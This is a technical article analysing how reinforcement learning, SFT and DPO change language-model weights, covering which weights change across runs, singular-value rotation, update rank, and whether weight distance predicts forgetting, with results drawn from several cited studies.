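Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning models trained from the same 1.5B checkpoint. For each weight in the 13th layer, they counted how many of the five runs had changed its stored value. The weights that changed in most runs formed stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix.

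Both kinds of stripe follow the division of attention into heads, each with its own small set of coordinates. Each row of the query, key or value matrix produces one of those coordinates, and each column of the output matrix takes one as input. The runs therefore tended to change the weights attached to particular coordinates of particular heads. In a separate training run, the stripes were visible after 240 updates and stayed in the same places at 720 and 1,200 updates as more weights changed. Zhu and colleagues found similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models.

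The overlap between runs (the share of weights changed in at least one run that changed in both) is similar in all seven matrices of this layer. The last column below gives the earlier bell-curve estimate of what rounding alone would produce, calculated for each matrix.

| Matrix in the 13th layer | Overlap between runs | Expected by chance | Estimate from weight size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.580 | 0.430 | 0.55 |
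| Key | 0.580 | 0.413 | 0.54 |
| Value | 0.597 | 0.467 | 0.57 |
| Output | 0.552 | 0.373 | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward, up | 0.578 | 0.443 | 0.56 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 0.575 | 0.437 | 0.55 |
| Feed-forward, down | 0.585 | 0.453 | 0.56 |

Weight size accounts for most of the excess over chance, but the actual overlap is 0.02 to 0.04 higher than weight size predicts in all seven matrices. The remainder could come from the bias that Zhu and colleagues propose, or from differences in weight size between rows, which a single bell curve leaves out.

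Differences in weight size between rows could also produce the stripes. In a typical run, about 60% of the weights in the query matrix changed. Under the same assumptions, about 78% of the weights would change in a row where they are half the usual size, and about 38% in a row where they are twice the usual size. Those rows would appear as stripes even if training moved every weight by a similar amount. Comparing the stripes with the average weight size in each row would test this.

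### Overlap across seeds, data and algorithms

Besides their two DPO runs with different seeds, Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs trained on two sources of preference pairs. All these runs started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. In a harder test, they compared a DPO run with the released PRIME model. Both started from the same Eurus 2 7B SFT checkpoint but used different seeds, data and algorithms.

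Each pair of figures in the table measures the overlap between two runs. The first figure is the share of the first run's changed weights that also changed in the second run, and the second figure is the share of the second run's changed weights that also changed in the first. The two figures differ when one run changed more weights than the other.

| What differed | Weights changed | Overlap | Expected by chance | Estimate from weight size alone |
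|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% | 58–63% for both |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% | 28–33%, 70–83% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% | 56–75%, 31–42% |

The lower estimates are calculated with the study's tolerance of 0.00001 for a model with a typical weight of 0.015, and the higher ones without the tolerance. All the observed overlaps fall within or slightly below these ranges. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign of a partly transferable subnetwork in the pretrained model. The estimates again suggest that it comes from the small weights the runs shared at the start.

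Two training runs can change the same weights in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of reinforcement learning models layer by layer, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. The two updates in each pair were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. Shared starting weights can explain why separate runs change many of the same positions, but they don't determine whether each weight goes up or down.

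## Does a small weight distance mean a small change in behaviour?

A small weight distance need not mean a small change in behaviour. Distance measures how far the weights moved but not in which direction, and two updates of the same size can have opposite effects. Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, whose post-training moved its weights by 12.7%. He added random numbers to every attention and feed-forward matrix in the base model, scaled so that each matrix moved exactly as far as it had in the real post-training. He then tested the models on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

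| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model plus a random update | 4.1% |
| Base model plus another random update | 4.8% |
| Base model plus the real update's singular values in random directions | 5.8% |
| Finished assistant, which contains the real update | 64.5% |
| Finished assistant plus a random update | 11.9% |

The training update produced a working assistant, but random updates of the same length removed almost all of the base model's ability to do arithmetic. A random update is almost exactly at right angles to the training update.

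Altaf limited the base model's answers to 256 tokens, and the damaged models often ran into that limit. But only 7% to 8% of the answers they finished were right, compared with 63% for the undamaged base model, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse. The five-point gain from the real update is less certain, because the base model saw eight worked examples before each problem, while the assistant got the problem in its usual chat format.

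On ordinary text, the real update looks more damaging than the random one. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was 18.1 on Wikipedia articles before either update, 33.1 after the random one and 50.1 after the real one. After the real update, the model writes like an assistant instead of a web page, so it predicts web pages badly. Whether an update counts as a large change in behaviour depends on which behaviour is tested.

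A 12.7% move is also far larger than the move in any RLVR stage. Shiromani's measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B suggest that a random update of about 0.1%, the usual distance for RLVR, would change the outputs by only about 0.0001 nats of KL per token. The GRPO updates on that model had hundreds of times as much effect as a random update of the same length would.

### Shrinking the real update

Altaf also tested *Timber* (2025), in which Taiqiang Wu and colleagues propose shrinking only the weakest directions of an update. As a control, he shrank the whole of the real update to about three quarters of its length, keeping its direction, and sampled eight answers to each GSM8K problem.

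The share of correct answers (pass@1) rose by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 4.5) to 65.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight (pass@8) rose by 2.7 points to 87.8%. *Timber*'s own edit had no measurable effect at its recommended setting. On these problems, Qwen3-0.6B did better when its weights were closer to the base model's.

The same change did not help on GPQA-Diamond's four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, although the interval just includes no change. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 46.6% to 54.0%, but the shortened update may simply have made the guesses more varied, since a model that guessed at random each time would reach 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68% on this measure.

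### Directions inside a weight matrix

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into separate channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel measures how far the input points along one direction, v, multiplies the result by a strength, σ, and outputs it along another direction, u. The strengths are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions.

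Take a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). It has one channel of strength 3 and one of strength 1. Here are two updates, each with a Frobenius norm of 0.1:

- Adding 0.1 to the 3 raises the leading strength to 3.1 and leaves all the directions where they were.
- Adding 0.1 to the zero in the top row leaves the strengths at about 3.002 and 0.999, but turns the leading input direction by about 2° and the leading output direction by 0.7°.

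In one of his random tests, Altaf gave the random update exactly the same singular values, or channel strengths, as the real one. Accuracy still fell to 5.8%, so these strengths are evidently not what makes an update useful.

### RLVR, SFT and the leading directions

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues measured how far training rotated the leading directions of each weight matrix. They examined Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT and then after RLVR, and a 1.5B model after a long RLVR run. They also examined two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar mathematics scores, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. RLVR barely rotated the leading directions and left the singular values almost unchanged, while SFT rotated the directions much more and visibly altered the singular values. Models that other groups had trained as agents, or with DPO and SimPO, resembled the RLVR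 models.

Much of this contrast follows from the lengths of the updates. A theorem that Zhu and colleagues use themselves limits the rotation:

sin(angle) ≤ largest singular value of ΔW / gap

The gap is the difference in strength between the weakest leading channel and the next one down. The norm of the update also limits the combined change in the singular values. An RLVR run that changes a matrix by 0.1% of its norm can shift the singular values by at most 0.1% of that norm in total, whatever the direction of the update.

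A fair comparison has to correct for length. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, made this correction for two public models built on Qwen2.5-14B. One was trained with RLVR and the other with SFT on a stronger model's answers.

| Measure | RLVR | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Change in singular values, relative to the norm of the base weights | about 0.0006% | about 1% for most matrix types, 40% for the attention output matrix |
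| Share of the squared update that changes singular values, relative to a random direction | 1.4 to 3.2 times, 1.9 on average | 117 to 4,810 times, 873 on average |

The second row doesn't depend on the length of the update. A matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 weights can change in 26 million independent ways, and only 5,120 of these alter its singular values to a first approximation. A random update therefore puts 1/5,120 of its squared length into changing them. The share for RLVR was slightly larger, so RLVR shows no special tendency to preserve the singular values. They stay the same mainly because almost any short update would leave them nearly unchanged.

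SFT still differs after the correction. In the attention output matrix, it put 4,810 / 5,120 ≈ 94% of the squared update into the singular values. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant would have nearly the same effect, since that changes every singular value and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Weight decay rescales matrices this way, but at ordinary settings it shrinks them by a few per cent at most, which could explain the 1% changes but not the 40% one. The two models also differed in data and training settings, so the contrast can't be attributed to the SFT objective alone.

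### Can RLVR work without changing the singular values?

In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues took a 1.5B model after more than 3,000 RLVR updates and restored its pre-RLVR singular values while keeping the new directions. The model retained most of its gains. Combining the new singular values with the old directions produced no comparable gains.

The change in singular values was only 3% as long as the whole update, so restoring them removed about a thousandth of the update's squared length. Most gains would probably survive the removal of a random thousandth, so this result may not show that the directions hold everything RLVR taught the model.

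Their training experiments are better evidence. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLVR reached an aggregate accuracy of 29.4% when they kept the singular values fixed and trained only the directions, and 29.6% when they trained both. In a separate test on a 1.7B model, training only the singular values brought little improvement, though that leaves very few numbers to train.

*The Path Not Taken* also reports that RLVR avoids "principal weights". Zhu and colleagues identified these by rebuilding each matrix from only its strongest channels and picking the largest entries. RLVR changed fewer of these weights than expected by chance. But they counted changes in bf16, which rounds larger weights more coarsely, and principal weights tend to be large, so the count misses more of their changes. The apparent avoidance was stronger when the small principal weights were left out, as we would expect if rounding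 contributed to it.

### Are updates "nearly full rank"?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates have more than 99% of the maximum rank. Rank counts every channel with a strength above zero, however weak, so this finding can't show that training changed everything roughly equally.

Suppose an update has 100 channels, one with a strength of 10 and the rest with a strength of 1. All 100 count towards the rank. Stable rank instead divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest squared strength:

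stable rank = (10² + 99 × 1²) / 10² = 1.99

The update has a stable rank of about 2, so it is about as concentrated as an update with two equally strong channels. If all 100 channels were equally strong, the stable rank would be 100.

Altaf applied several such measures to his SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, to random matrices of the same shapes and to the model's pretrained weights. The first three rows below are percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over matrices.

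| Measure | SFT update | Random matrix | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels with at least 1% of the largest strength | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Channels needed for 90% of the squared length | 54.1% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Squared length in the strongest channel | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The SFT update looks like noise by the first measure but is 4.5 times as concentrated as noise by stable rank. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that together hold most of the squared length. Altaf found the same pattern in all thirteen pairs of released models, although rounding obscures it in the smallest updates.

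How concentrated the update is depends little on what the model learned. On this model, training on Wikipedia and on Python code gave stable ranks of 9.3% and 9.4%, close to SFT's 9.7%. DPO gave 5.3% with real preferences and 5.5% with half the preference labels swapped. Training on Wikipedia text with its words shuffled gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%.

Even the strongest directions depend only partly on the data. For each matrix, Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of two updates, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. Two SFT runs with different seeds and data samples scored 0.32, and the SFT and code updates scored 0.20. Random directions scored 0.04, so some directions seem to be common to fine-tuning in general.

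Rank can also mislead when applied to the model's weights. *Timber* measured the effective rank of whole weight matrices, a count in which stronger channels count for more, and found that post-training hardly changed it. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. In Qwen3-0.6B, the real update changed the effective rank by 0.13%, and the random update that ruined the model's arithmetic changed it by only 0.5%. Because effective rank can stay nearly the same when a model is badly damaged, a small change in it doesn't show that post-training is superficial.

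### Reinforcement learning with one direction per matrix

Reinforcement learning needs surprisingly few directions, given the long tails of full updates. Zhu and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning. At rank 1, LoRA adds the product of two vectors to each weight matrix, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

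So one direction per matrix can be enough for what a model learns in such a run, but this doesn't show that full training uses only one. The many other directions in a full update might contribute to the same behaviour or do almost nothing, and a rank-1 run could succeed in either case. Low rank also doesn't imply a short distance, since a rank-1 update can have any length. The straight-line extrapolations of RLVR runs don't show that the updates are low-rank either, because they follow one direction through time, and that direction can itself be a full-rank matrix.

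A more direct test would cut a full RLVR update down to its strongest channels and measure the resulting model's performance. Altaf did this with the much larger post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B. He kept roughly the strongest eighth of the channels and deleted the rest, which held 59% of the update's squared length. On 300 GSM8K problems, pass@1 fell from 63.4% to 59.3%. Deleting only about the weakest sixth, which held 1.1% of the squared length, had no measurable effect.

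Zhu and colleagues explain the rank-1 result by arguing that RLVR works outside the leading directions, where a small add-on matrix is enough. To test this, they compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that trains the leading directions. PiSSA was not clearly better than LoRA, and training with it often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

This fits their explanation, but step length could also be responsible. PiSSA starts both of its add-on matrices at sizeable values, while ordinary LoRA starts one at zero. PiSSA can therefore change the model's weights more in each step at the same learning rate. The comparison used ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and only 200 steps, so it doesn't show how far rank 1 would be enough in a longer run.

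### What predicts forgetting?

*RL's Razor* is the most direct test of whether weight distance predicts lost abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO without a KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings. They then tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

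At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after mathematics training. The learning rates overlapped (0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO and 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT), so this is a better comparison than the many in which SFT's rate was 50 times as high.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed far more runs than were practical with a language model, so they trained a small three-layer network on two tasks, recognising pictures of clothing and telling whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. By using 15 learning rates and saving checkpoints during training, they collected about 500 results for each training method.

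The network had to answer with a digit, and any even digit was a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, it gives each even digit a probability of 12% and each odd digit 8%. There are many ways to become perfectly accurate:

- Drop the odd digits and give each even digit 20%. The KL divergence of the new answers from the old ones is ln(0.20 / 0.12) ≈ 0.51 nats.
- Always answer "0" for an even image, as one set of SFT labels required. The KL divergence is ln(1 / 0.12) ≈ 2.12 nats.

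Reinforcement learning tends towards the first of these changes, while SFT goes wherever its labels lead.

The researchers fitted a curve relating forgetting to each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
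| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L2 norm weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

Forward KL averages over the original model's answers, and reverse KL averages over the trained model's. Both predicted forgetting much better than any measure of the weights. Some networks moved a long way without forgetting, and others forgot a lot after a small move.

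The weight measures' R² of 0.34 to 0.58 still corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 to 0.76, so networks that moved farther did tend to forget more. The Fisher-weighted norm should have done better in theory, because for small updates it approximates the KL divergence on the old task. Its modest score suggests that many of these updates were too large for the approximation, or that the researchers' version of the Fisher matrix was too simple. RLVR moves a language model's weights by only about a thousandth of their size, so the table's results may not apply to it. For the language models, the researchers report an R² of 0.71 for KL but none for weight distance.

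They also manipulated KL directly. For the small network, they calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. So SFT doesn't inevitably cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and much depends on how far its training answers are from what the model would have said.

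Another test on the chemistry task supports this. GRPO learns from both right and wrong answers, so the researchers also trained a model only on its own correct answers. It behaved much like the GRPO model. A model trained with SimPO on right and wrong answers written by other models behaved much like the SFT model. The source of the answers mattered more than whether training included wrong ones.

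### Larger weight changes with smaller internal drift

A model's hidden states are the vectors that pass between its layers. *RL's Razor* compared the hidden states of trained models with those of the original model on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The score measures how closely two models match in which paragraphs have similar hidden states. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the original, and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

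In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of SFT and found less of this drift in the model whose weights changed more. They trained one model on ordinary mathematics problems with solutions, and the other on explanations of the theorems behind those solutions, including when each theorem applies. Both runs used LoRA, with the same learning rate and batch size.

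| | Trained on solutions | Trained on theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm of the weight change | 0.506% | 0.602% |
| Average drift of hidden states at the end of the prompt | 87.1% | 27.8% |

In all 28 layers, the theorem model's weights moved farther but its hidden states drifted less. In the model trained on solutions, each layer's weights changed by about half a per cent, but the drift grew from 6% after the first layer to about 142% near the end. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so small changes that point in compatible directions can build up.

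Peng and colleagues also found that training on solutions, which changed the weights less than training on theorems, lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on a test of basic arithmetic problems from 56.3% to 39.0%. After training on theorems, the score was 57.2%.

The drift measurement covers one trained model of each kind and only the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state largely reflects how the model is about to begin its answer. Training on solutions more than doubled the average length of Llama's answers on one benchmark, so some of the drift may be a change in answering style rather than a loss of knowledge. The difference in weight distance is also modest, and a somewhat longer run on theorems could have produced it. But the results are enough to show that a model whose weights moved less has not always changed less internally.

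### Is distance still a useful warning sign?

The distance between two checkpoints takes little compute to measure and requires no test questions, and it can cover abilities that nobody thought to test. Within a single run, a model's behaviour usually changes more as its weights move farther from the start. Across methods, SFT usually moves the weights farther than reinforcement learning and also causes more forgetting. If nothing else is known about two fine-tuned versions of a model, it is reasonable to start by checking the one that moved farther.

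That pattern doesn't show that distance causes forgetting. The learning rate and the number of steps largely set the distance, while the training answers largely determine what the outputs become. Developers tend to use higher learning rates for SFT and to train on answers from other sources, so longer distances and greater forgetting would often occur together even if neither caused the other. Distance also doesn't indicate how much a model has learned, as Altaf's DPO run with half the labels swapped showed.

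Weight distance and KL can also rank the same models differently. In Shiromani's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B at the middle learning rate, DPO moved the weights half as far as SFT but changed the outputs almost three times as much. Shiromani did not measure KL on the new task, so these values don't directly predict forgetting.

A direct test would be to train the same model with SFT and with reinforcement learning until the weights had moved equally far in both runs, then compare how much each run had made the model forget. If SFT still caused more forgetting, distance could not explain the difference. The language models in *RL's Razor* would suit this test well because the learning rates used for the two methods already overlapped.
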